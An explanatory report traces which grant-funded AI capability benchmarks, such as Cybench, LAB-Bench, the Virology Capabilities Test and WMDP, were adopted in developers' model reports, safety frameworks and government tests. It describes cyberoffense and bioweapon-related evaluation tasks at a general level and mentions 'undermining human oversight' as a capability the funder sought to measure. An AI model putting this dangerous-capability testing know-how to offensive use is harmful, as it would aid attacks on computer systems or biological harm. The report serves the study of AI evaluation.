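# Whether grant-funded AI capability benchmarks were used in frontier model reports, safety frameworks and government tests

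## Funded benchmarks and what counts as adoption

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, with a scoring rule, used to measure what an AI model can do. Between 2023 and 2025, foundations, AI developers and governments paid for many new benchmarks, a good number of which tested dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems. The funders hoped the results would inform decisions about frontier models, the most capable models of the day. A benchmark can only do that if people other than its builders use it. Some of the new benchmarks were used by others, but there is no visible evidence that the rest were.

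Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest foundation funder. In November 2023 it published a call for new benchmarks of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some experts expected systems built on LLMs to outperform human professionals at almost every task within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. The foundation wrote that existing benchmarks were "not up to the task of settling this question". Most of them posed self-contained questions. Of the few that tested a model acting on its own, some used text adventures or video games, and most of the rest set small errands such as finding a simple fact on the web. Even a perfect score on those errands would not show how close a model was to doing anything consequential. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, experts who worried about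 AI and experts who did not made the same forecasts for two well-known benchmarks, but they still disagreed about the risk afterwards.

Much regulatory and self-regulatory decision-making already "rests on capability evaluations", according to the slides for the call's webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations expressed concern that current evaluation "isn't mature enough to play this role". It asked for tests hard enough to show that a model is dangerous, since existing tests could at best show that a model is not dangerous. A year later, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

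### How a capability benchmark works

Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark from Stanford University, contains 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a secret string, the flag (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024). Each task has a description of the goal, starter files and a program that checks the answer. In one task, the model receives the source code of a login page and the address of a server running that page. The code reveals a username and password, and it has a bug that lets an attacker bypass the one-time password. The model's copy of the files contains only a dummy flag, so it has to attack the live server to get the real one. It scores 1 for submitting the right flag and 0 otherwise.

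Pass-or-fail scoring loses a lot of information when most models fail, so the Stanford team also broke each task into subtasks with their own questions, such as which file contains the credentials or which contains the bug. In one run, GPT-4o scored 4/5 on the login task's subtasks.

A harness is the software that presents a benchmark's tasks to the model, gives the model its tools and records the score. In Cybench, the model writes a command, and the harness runs it on a Linux machine and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of turns. Changing the harness can change the score. When Zhang and colleagues gave models a more flexible terminal or web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than with the standard setup and GPT-4o did worse. Two organisations can therefore run the same benchmark on the same model and honestly report different scores. Open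 Philanthropy accordingly reserves the word "evaluation" for the whole process, including test conditions and reporting, and "benchmark" for the standard set of tasks.

Cybench is a set of agent tasks. Open Philanthropy defines an agent as an LLM combined with a program that executes the actions the model selects, returns the outcomes to it and keeps a history. In a question set, the model only reads questions and answers them. Question sets are cheap to run and easy to mark, but they measure knowledge more directly than the ability to complete a task. A chatbot can give advice on stealing someone's identity, but a capable agent could take every step itself. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call was for agent benchmarks only. It gave priority to tasks that resemble real work, that would matter if a model could do them, and that allow scores to rise gradually. To get such tasks, the foundation would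 accept benchmarks that cost thousands of dollars to run, needed human graders or had only ten or twenty tasks. Those terms are reasonable for measurement but may be less suited to adoption, because outside testers have to pay for the runs and the graders.

A raw score means little without a comparison. The usual one is a human baseline, the score of people, typically experts, on the same tasks. In 2025, Open Philanthropy cited scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, of 69.7% for experts with doctorates and 87.7% for OpenAI's o3 model. Cybench instead uses the time the fastest human team took to solve each task in competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The Stanford team tested eight models in 2024, and without subtasks to guide them, none solved a task that had taken the fastest human team longer than 11 minutes.

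A benchmark becomes less useful through contamination, which occurs when its test items appear in a model's training text. The model may then score well by recall. Builders guard against this with a held-out set, which is a group of test items they keep private so that nobody can train a model on them. The Stanford team, whose tasks are public, relied on recent competitions instead. Governments have also adopted the idea of private test data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme, launched in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers have not seen. However, outsiders cannot run a fully private benchmark without the builder's help.

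The other is saturation, the point at which leading models score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a network of government testing bodies), advises anyone testing frontier models to check for saturation before choosing a benchmark. Benchmarks can saturate quickly. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were scoring close to 100% on cyber tests run by the UK government's institute, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A benchmark that drops out of use after two years may have become too easy, which is different from never having been used.

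### Three places where a result can matter

Benchmark use is most visible in the model report, also called a system card or model card, which a developer publishes to describe a new model's abilities and risks. The developer chooses the benchmarks, usually runs them itself, decides which results to publish and doesn't have to act on any of them. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes a wider shift in which companies' press releases and blog posts, with results on selected benchmarks, have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main way to compare models. Companies may include a high score in such documents because it helps sell the model.

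Benchmark results can have greater consequences under a safety framework, a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. The policy centres on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. For example, if a model can give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, the company must tighten security or hold the model back until better protections exist. Benchmark results are one way to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and the developer usually explains its judgement in the model report.

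*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It found that most kept a great deal of discretion, using phrases like "may consider" even for steps as serious as pausing development. These frameworks are starting to have some legal force. Companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that obliges them to supply a framework. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

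Government tests, unlike model reports and safety frameworks, are not written by the developer. The two most important testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives the American body a newer name, CAISSI. Their staff test models, in some cases before release, and can choose benchmarks that the developer would not have chosen. The results mostly lead to advice. The British institute helps companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). The American framework for testing models' hacking abilities is voluntary, according to *US finalises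 voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

American testing has also become harder to see from outside. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The testing centre has also stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) noted in November. Open Philanthropy had already said in early 2025 that testers had privately used some of the tasks it funded. When a search of public documents finds no use of a benchmark, "no use found" is therefore more accurate than "unused".

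### Four levels of adoption

Adoption means use of a benchmark by someone other than its builders. It comes in degrees, and four levels are enough to separate the cases that matter:

1. Mentioned. A model report, safety framework or government document names the benchmark but gives no result.
2. Score reported. A developer runs the benchmark on its own model, or has someone else run it, and publishes the number.
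3. Cited in a threshold decision. The developer uses the result as part of its stated reasons for concluding that a model has or has not reached a capability threshold.
4. Run by a government tester. UK AISI, CAISI or a similar body chooses the benchmark and runs it on a frontier model.

A single case at level 3 or 4 is better evidence of influence than a long list of mentions. Mentioning a benchmark takes a developer almost no effort, and a company that includes one in a report tends to carry it over to the next, so ten mentions may reflect one decision. A threshold decision is stronger evidence because the company would have had to argue differently if the score had been much higher or lower. A government tester's choice of benchmark is also stronger evidence, because the tester has limited staff, limited time with each model, many other benchmarks to pick from, and no product to advertise.

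*More than Marketing?* (2024), an interview study of practitioners, found that a better benchmark score was enough for a model to count as good in research, but not in product or policy decisions. A poor score was also more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to rule it in. For a safety decision, we should check whether anyone's conclusion depended on the score, which a table of results alone does not show.

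The levels are not a perfect ranking, because level 3 is closest to a consequence while level 4 is better evidence of independence. A government test may lead to nothing, and a developer may cite a benchmark as one of thirty supporting a conclusion it had already reached. At level 2, a developer that commissions a benchmark from an outside group and reports its own score on it counts as a user because it did not build the test, but this is weak evidence that anyone was persuaded by the benchmark.

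LAB-Bench, which covers skills used in biology research, and Cybench both reached the top level of adoption early. The British and American AI safety institutes used both benchmarks in their pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, as Open Philanthropy noted in its 2025 call for proposals.

### Tying a benchmark to a grant

A benchmark counts as funded if its funder (usually on a grants page) or its own paper (in an acknowledgement) names a grant, prize, contract or commission from 2023 to 2025 as a source of its money. It is not enough that a grant and a benchmark share a subject, or that a researcher received a grant from the same foundation for other work. The award date is then checked against the release date.

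Whether a benchmark counts as grant-funded depends partly on when it was released. Suppose a university lab releases a set of chemistry questions in May 2023. In February 2024 a foundation gives the lab a grant "to develop benchmarks for AI in chemistry", and a year later a developer reports its new model's score on the 2023 questions. That score would not count as adoption of grant-funded work, even though the lab and subject match the grant, because the questions were public nine months before the award and the grant did not pay for them. If the lab later wrote a harder second version and thanked the foundation in the paper, that version would qualify, and only scores on it would count.

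Cybench counts as a grant-funded benchmark, although the funder's entry for the grant does not name it. The entry, Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, gives an award date of July 2024 and describes a benchmark of LLM agents' cyberoffense abilities under Percy Liang, who is also an author of the Cybench paper. The paper acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy, which later listed Cybench among the benchmarks it had funded through the 2023 call. The paper came out in August 2024, only a month after the recorded award, which is too little time to assemble and check 40 hacking tasks. Much of the work must have come before the award date, so it is hard to say how much of Cybench the grant paid for, let alone whether the benchmark would have found users without the money.

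When a researcher receives more than one grant, the dates limit which grant could have supported a given benchmark. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* records an award in April 2025 that followed support in January 2024. A hacking benchmark that Kang's group released between those dates could have been partly supported by the 2024 funding, if the paper or the funder says so, but not by the 2025 award.

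## What the grant records show was paid for

The largest documented sum came from Open Philanthropy, which made $25 million in grants through a call for proposals that it opened in November 2023 and closed in July 2024. It expected each project to cost between $300,000 and $3 million and take six months to two years. The grants could also pay for computing and access to the models under test. Anyone could apply, including companies, though companies' grants would be restricted to the benchmark project.

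The foundation wanted to know whether and when AI agents could replace people in large professions, cause destruction on a huge scale, or greatly speed up research, especially research on AI itself. It recognised that hard benchmarks might help developers build dangerous AI sooner, but funded them because it judged that the benefits outweighed this risk.

### What the 2023 call would and would not fund

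Open Philanthropy judged proposals by what it called the "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

Construct validity is how closely a measurement tracks what it is meant to measure. A life-satisfaction survey, for example, is a poor measure of well-being if unhappy people give cheerful answers because they think they should. For agent benchmarks, the foundation wanted to measure real-world impact, so it preferred tasks that come up in real jobs. It held games to a higher standard because sceptics and believers would draw different conclusions from the same chess score.

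A task is consequential if a wide range of researchers would agree that an agent able to do it could transform the economy or pose massive risks. The foundation's most extreme example was AI executive Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars. Applicants' tasks did not have to be that ambitious, but at least one task in the benchmark should take a typical expert in a common, well-paid profession a few hours or more. Most of the others could be shorter and simpler.

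Scores on a continuous scale rise gradually as models improve. Scores on several older benchmarks had jumped from below 10% to above 50% in a short time, which gives little warning before a model reaches a capability threshold. Open Philanthropy said it did not know how to prevent such jumps, but suggested giving partial credit and including easier tasks that form part of harder ones. For example, an agent that fails to trick someone into giving up a password could still earn marks for researching its target and writing a plausible email.

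The call excluded question sets for a bare model, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU. It also excluded tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, tests of their values, and projects whose main aim was to build a better agent. It did not accept surveys or randomised trials either, but a second call, presented with the first in *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, was open to other research on how LLMs would affect the world.

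Percy Liang, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Florian Tramèr, three of the outside researchers who commented on a draft of the benchmark call, later led projects that it funded. This is unsurprising in a small field, but it means some grantees saw a version of the criteria before other applicants did.

### Who received the money

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and the foundation Good Ventures pays for many of them. Good Ventures keeps its own list, which usually includes the award date. Many of Open Philanthropy's pages omit that date.

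Cybersecurity received the most, about $8.2 million in six grants, and the projects overlapped a good deal. Stanford, Illinois and a small organisation called Straumli all set out to measure how well agents attack computer systems. New York University proposed something similar with a partner, New Foundry, according to Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. The University of Maryland's project was more about defence. UMIACS, a computing institute at the university, describes plans for benchmarks and for agents that find, analyse and patch weaknesses. A developer that wants only one or two cyber benchmarks has several to choose from, so some of these projects might have struggled to find users even if all were good.

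The largest grant, and the only one for biology, went to FutureHouse, a nonprofit trying to build AI systems that can conduct research. It was for $2,946,250 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*.

Another $4.9 million went to benchmarks of research in other fields, mostly AI. The exception is a Center for Open Science project on how well LLMs evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research (Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark*). Hashimoto's Stanford project was a large experiment on the quality of AI-generated research ideas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*. The Algorithmic Research Group set out to measure how far agents can speed up AI research. The group already had support from Open Philanthropy in September 2023, two months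 before the call opened, so its later work may have built on earlier work (Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)*).

Benchmarks for software and office work received about $2.9 million. Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* and *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark* each cover one occupation. Its *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks* describes a project covering the web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants. These grants fit the call's focus on jobs, but their subjects are less closely related to the dangers that safety frameworks cover.

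The table lists the grants that the funders attribute to the 2023 call. A dash in the fifth column means the funder has not publicly named a resulting benchmark.

| Recipient (project lead) | Sum | Award date | Subject of the benchmark | Benchmark named by the funder | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | March 2024 | Biology research and development | LAB-Bench | Good Ventures |
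| Stanford (Percy Liang) | $2,937,000 | July 2024 | Cyberoffense | Cybench | Good Ventures |
| New York University (Alex Leader, Dan Zhao, He He) | $2,077,350 | July 2024 | Cyber operations | – | Good Ventures |
| Maryland (Yizheng Chen) | $1,721,079 | Not given | Cybersecurity | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | July 2024 | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research | – | Good Ventures |
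| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | August 2024 | Speeding up AI research | – | Good Ventures |
| Princeton (Karthik Narasimhan) | $1,045,620 | May 2024 | Software engineering | – | Good Ventures |
| Stanford (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | $880,000 | Not given | Ideas for machine learning research | – | Longterm Wiki |
| Princeton (Arvind Narayanan) | $863,143 | Not given | AI research and development | – | Open Philanthropy |
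| Illinois (Daniel Kang) | $800,000 | Probably January 2024 | Hacking | – | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley (Koushik Sen) | $739,866 | Not given | Software engineering | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon (Graham Neubig) | $547,452 | March 2024 | Web-based office work | – | Good Ventures |
| Cambridge in America (Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke) | $517,693 | July 2024 | Data science | – | Good Ventures |
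| Straumli (Paul Bricman) | $400,000 | Not given | Cyberoffense | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | Not given | Speeding up AI research | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Daniel Kang | $265,000 | April 2025 | Hacking | – | Good Ventures |
| ETH Zürich (Florian Tramèr) | $130,000 | Not given | Attacks that defeat published defences | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $100,000 | Not given | Forecasting | – | Open Philanthropy |
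| Minnesota (Dongyeop Kang) | $74,132 | Not given | Legal work | – | Open Philanthropy |

These nineteen grants add up to $19.2 million. Excluding the two made after Open Philanthropy announced the $25 million total, they leave about $7.1 million of that total unaccounted for. Some of it may have gone to grants whose entries do not mention the call. One candidate is a $756,396 award to Boston University in July 2024 for a project on machine learning research. The award appears in Good Ventures' *Trustees of Boston University — LLM Research Benchmark*.

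### From grants to named benchmarks

The grant entries give the subject of a planned benchmark but not its eventual name, and the funders do not seem to add the name later. The two names in the table come from a footnote to the 2025 call, where Open Philanthropy gave LAB-Bench and Cybench as examples of benchmarks funded through the 2023 call. FutureHouse built LAB-Bench and has the only biology grant in the table, so matching the two is fairly safe. Because the footnote gave only examples, a dash in the table does not mean that a project failed. Papers on other benchmarks may acknowledge Open Philanthropy's support.

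Even when a grant is linked by name to a benchmark, it is unclear what the money paid for. The Cybench paper appeared only a month after the recorded award to Stanford, but the call had been open since November 2023, and the lab may have started work expecting a grant. The award of $2,937,000, almost the maximum the call envisaged, also looks large for 40 tasks taken from existing competitions, so much of it probably paid for later work.

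### How the criteria changed in 2025

Open Philanthropy opened its next call in early 2025, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million and a deadline of April 1, according to its launch post. Benchmarks were now only one of three areas it would fund, along with research on how to test models and ways to give outside testers secure access to them.

Open Philanthropy's criteria for benchmarks moved closer to what safety frameworks need. In 2023 applicants could propose a test of accounting or web browsing. In 2025 every benchmark had to measure an ability that could contribute to a global catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy named the abilities it cared about most: AI research, cyberoffense, mastering unfamiliar hostile environments, and undermining human oversight. Applicants who wanted to test a different ability had to explain how it would lead to a catastrophe.

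The required difficulty also rose. The hardest tasks in 2023 were meant to take an ordinary expert a few hours, but the new ones would probably have to challenge the world's best experts for days. Open Philanthropy had seen how quickly its own benchmarks could become too easy. An updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten people in two of the five LAB-Bench categories that testers tried.

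Construct validity stayed on the list, but gradual scoring dropped from one of the three main criteria to a bonus. The list also added two scientific requirements. Builders should keep a representative held-out set and report how scores on it differ from scores on the public tasks, and they should document the model, prompts and software behind each result.

Benchmarks also earned a bonus if they ran on common software, preferably Inspect, a free harness developed by UK AISI. The 2023 call had pointed applicants to a shared task format that UK AISI was using at the time, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but ease of setup was optional. The preference for Inspect probably matters for adoption, because government testers can run an Inspect benchmark with little extra engineering.

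The largest benchmark grant identified from the call so far is $3,390,000 over three years to Dawn Song's group at Berkeley. The benchmark will test agents on every stage of a cyberattack, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*. The grant was awarded in June 2025, so the project may run until 2028, and its absence from earlier model reports would not be evidence that developers had chosen not to use it. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists two more awards from the same month that fit the call's aims: $1,922,145 to Stanford for "robust AI benchmarks" and $10,943,400 to OpenMined for secure testing of LLMs. The database does not list which call funded either award, and the OpenMined award is more than twice the advertised maximum.

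### Money from AI developers

Frontier model companies have paid for benchmarks both jointly and on their own. Their joint effort is the AI Safety Fund, set up in late 2023 with more than $10 million. Its donors include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the four companies. The independent Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, and the forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

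The fund paid for two finished biology benchmarks, both described in Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (2025). The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments. The other benchmark, from Nemesys Insights, has about 1,000 prompts that follow the steps towards a bacterial weapon. In June 2025, safety teams, regulators and academics could already get the virology test, but the bacterial benchmark was waiting for a review of whether releasing it would be dangerous.

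The forum does not say what either benchmark cost. According to DevelopmentAid, Meridian ran a biosecurity call that offered between $350,000 and $600,000 per award. That gives a rough idea of the scale, but these two grants may have come from an earlier round.

Four developers helped to pay for the virology test, so a score reported by one of them is weaker evidence of outside interest than a score reported by a company that did not fund it. Meridian's role partly offsets this weakness, because it acted as an independent manager between the companies and the researchers.

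A second round gave more than $5 million to 11 groups, an average of over $450,000 each, chosen from more than 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists benchmarks of experimental design from FutureHouse, tests of agents on potentially harmful tasks from SecureBio, and another benchmark from Nemesys. Other grants in the round went to monitoring and detection tools. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* dates the announcement to December 11, 2025, so these projects had little chance of appearing in that year's model reports.

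Anthropic also issued its own call for tests in 2024, *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*. It was interested in tests of long research projects, of fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong, and of the tacit knowledge that people pick up only by working in a lab. It also wanted better tests of the filters that detect harmful outputs. A search found no list of recipients or sums, so the call cannot be connected to a particular benchmark. Epoch AI's *Funders* mentions a "small pilot for new benchmark" for Anthropic in 2024, but not whether it resulted from the call.

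OpenAI's best-known purchase is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions, and it can see the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch keeps as a held-out set, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The price is not public. Unlike a grant funder, the payer in a commission like this owns the test and can study most of it before testing its own models.

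### Prizes and government money

Prizes are usually awarded after the work is done, so they don't fund it directly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks. Cybench won a first prize, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real flaws in web applications, won a second prize. According to SafeBench, second prizes were worth $20,000 each, a fortieth of the Illinois hacking grant. The builders may have benefited more from the publicity than from the money.

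Government spending is harder to trace. The UK AI Security Institute runs a fund for outside research and, in June 2025, invited applicants to a webinar on what it wanted to support. It had earlier asked outsiders for evaluations of extreme risks, but that request had closed by the time of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. Epoch AI lists the British technology department and the EU AI Office, which oversees the EU's AI Act, as clients, but only for consultations and without amounts. The list may also omit engagements worth less than $30,000.

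Governments do not always pay for the tests made for them. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month project to test AI models for manipulation on behalf of the EU AI Office. The government share of benchmark spending is unknown without figures for contracts in Britain, the United States and the EU. Foundations publish their grants, so their share may look larger than it is.

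### Benchmarks with more than one funder

Some benchmarks have several funders that each paid for a different part. The AI Safety Fund supported the development of the Virology Capabilities Test. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy added $37,000 to improve the test's human baseline, which came from virologists working alone, by measuring how experts score as a group (Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*). It also gave SecureBio about $18,500 for a public dashboard of models' biology scores, according to Open Philanthropy's grant list. Neither Open Philanthropy grant paid for the test's questions.

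Open Philanthropy similarly funded only a late and probably small part of FrontierMath, so calling it an Open Philanthropy benchmark would overstate the foundation's role. Epoch AI records that OpenAI paid for the original problems and that Open Philanthropy gave $70,000 for improvements in March 2025. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported a pilot of a separate set of open problems in December 2025.

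Funding is hardest to trace for Daniel Kang's research. Open Philanthropy made two grants totaling $1,065,000 for his hacking benchmarks. A further $680,000 pays for research on what benchmarks measure in general and, according to Good Ventures, came from a funding call on AI governance. The AI Safety Fund has separately supported work at the University of Illinois on the cyber risks of agents that operate computers. Kang also helped build CVE-Bench, which won the SafeBench prize. None of these funders names CVE-Bench as the product of a grant, so only an acknowledgement in its paper could show which of them, if any, paid for it.

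## Biology benchmarks in developers' model reports

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the latest model reports of eight AI developers. The public biology benchmarks they found most often were LAB-Bench, the Virology Capabilities Test and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

Open Philanthropy helped fund LAB-Bench, and the AI Safety Fund helped fund the virology test. A search found no grant behind WMDP, but it is still a useful comparison because developers ran it alongside the other two.

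### How the three benchmarks work

LAB-Bench has 2,457 questions about everyday research tasks, such as finding a fact in a particular paper, reading a figure, working with DNA sequences or spotting the error in a laboratory procedure. FutureHouse released it in July 2024 to track progress towards automating scientific research (Rodriques 2024, *LAB-Bench*), not to measure danger.

All the questions are multiple-choice, because FutureHouse did not trust software to mark written answers in most categories. This makes the benchmark cheap to run, but a model can rule out the unlikely options and guess. Rodriques saw this in the hardest part, 41 "Cloning Scenarios" that would each take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes. Some models beat chance by skipping the hard questions and guessing on the easier ones. The human baseline for these scenarios is also weak, because many human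 testers did not think the questions were worth the effort, so a model that beats it may still do worse than a biologist who is trying.

FutureHouse published 80% of the questions and withheld 20% to check whether models have trained on the public ones. Rodriques thanked Open Philanthropy for "generous support for our evaluation work", which agrees with the funder's account. The release came four months after the recorded award, so the two-year grant probably also paid for later work.

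Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built WMDP, presented in *The WMDP Benchmark*, to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and to test methods for removing that knowledge (unlearning). Experts wrote four-option questions on topics close to the dangerous ones and removed anything sensitive. The work cost more than $200,000. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the version in use in 2026 has about 3,670, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry.

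Unlearning researchers aim for a low WMDP score. Li and colleagues' method cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Researchers still use WMDP this way, for example in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026).

Developers mostly report WMDP scores as a sign of how risky a model is. Li and colleagues warned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working series of steps.

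The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, measures how well a model gives practical advice on laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio discarded any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio also left out material it considered too hazardous, so the test covers standard, everyday laboratory methods.

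In SecureBio's recommended format, each question lists several statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. A blind guess succeeds about one time in sixteen on a question with four statements, compared with one in four on WMDP.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, a lower score than SecureBio had expected, even though it gave them only questions from their own areas of expertise. Each official answer reflects the consensus of a few virologists, and individual experts often missed it. Models, which have learned from the whole field's writing, may be better at reproducing a consensus. Models also consistently disagreed with the official answer on a few questions. Part of the gap between models and experts may therefore reflect how the test defines a right answer.

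### What each developer reported

Ho and Berg found that multiple-choice and similar automatically graded tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are based on only ten tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and five for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding or removing one test would have changed OpenAI's share by at least ten percentage points. Most of the other tests needed people to grade written answers or to try to get dangerous help from the model.

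**Anthropic** reported the most on biology benchmarks. Its Claude 3 report, in early 2024, had a few paragraphs on two or three biology tests. The Claude 4 report, about fifteen months later, had more than ten pages on them, including the virology test and four parts of LAB-Bench: figures, sequences, protocols and Cloning Scenarios.

Anthropic called the virology test saturated because its model had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg thought this was a mistake because the best score by any model at the time was 43.8%, which left plenty of room to improve. LAB-Bench stayed in Anthropic's reports for at least another six months. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) cites the November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 as evidence that models had passed the human level on Cloning Scenarios.

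**OpenAI** used its own version of ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about faulty laboratory procedures, in its December 2024 report on o1. The model had to write an answer instead of choosing one, so OpenAI's scores are not comparable with those of other developers. The harder format probably kept the benchmark useful for longer. OpenAI was still reporting ProtocolQA results in 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex remained below the expert score of 54%.

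According to Ho and Berg, the biology section in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini was much shorter than those in its reports on o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI may have dropped some tests, or it may just have described them in less detail.

**Google DeepMind** ran WMDP's biology and chemistry questions on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also ran the virology test, but its reports use the test's earlier name, VMQA, so a search for the current name would miss it.

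**Meta** published almost nothing about biology tests for Llama 4 in 2025. It wrote that it had tested the models for chemical, biological and similar risks, but it described only red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is far more detailed. It compares a fairly small open-weight programming model, which anyone can download, with three other open models. The table shows the scores as percentages.

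| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 78.1 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 86.3 | – |
| WMDP, chemistry | 64.6 | 76.5 | 65.9 | 73.3 | – |
| Virology test, text questions only | 23.8 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 22.0 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.2 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 48.1 | 31.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7 | 41.8 | 38.5 | 47.4 | 33.0 |

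The last two rows are newer SecureBio tests in the same style as the virology test. WMDP biology no longer separates Llama 4 Maverick from gpt-oss-120b, which have practically the same score on it, but SecureBio's tests do. On the virology test, gpt-oss-120b is 13 points ahead, though the exact gap is uncertain because there were only 101 text questions and each score has a margin of error of about eight points. It also leads on both of the newer tests.

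Meta used the literature, protocol and sequence parts of LAB-Bench. All four models scored below human experts on these, except on the literature questions when given a tool to search the relevant papers. LAB-Bench was therefore still hard for small open models after the leading models had largely saturated it.

Meta used these results to help decide whether its model had reached a risk threshold. It concluded that the model was no more dangerous than other open models and rated it "moderate" under its safety framework. Summer Yue, the contact for Meta's report, had helped to build WMDP while at Scale AI.

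**xAI** has the least documented use of biology benchmarks among these five developers. By June 2025 it had written in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four biology tests, but Ho and Berg found no results. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who both work for SecureBio, later wrote in *2025 in Review* that all five developers had cited SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk management frameworks. Because a framework can cite a test without reporting a score, their statement supports only a mention by xAI, the lowest level of adoption.

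Ho and Berg found no published biology tests from the other three companies they examined, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

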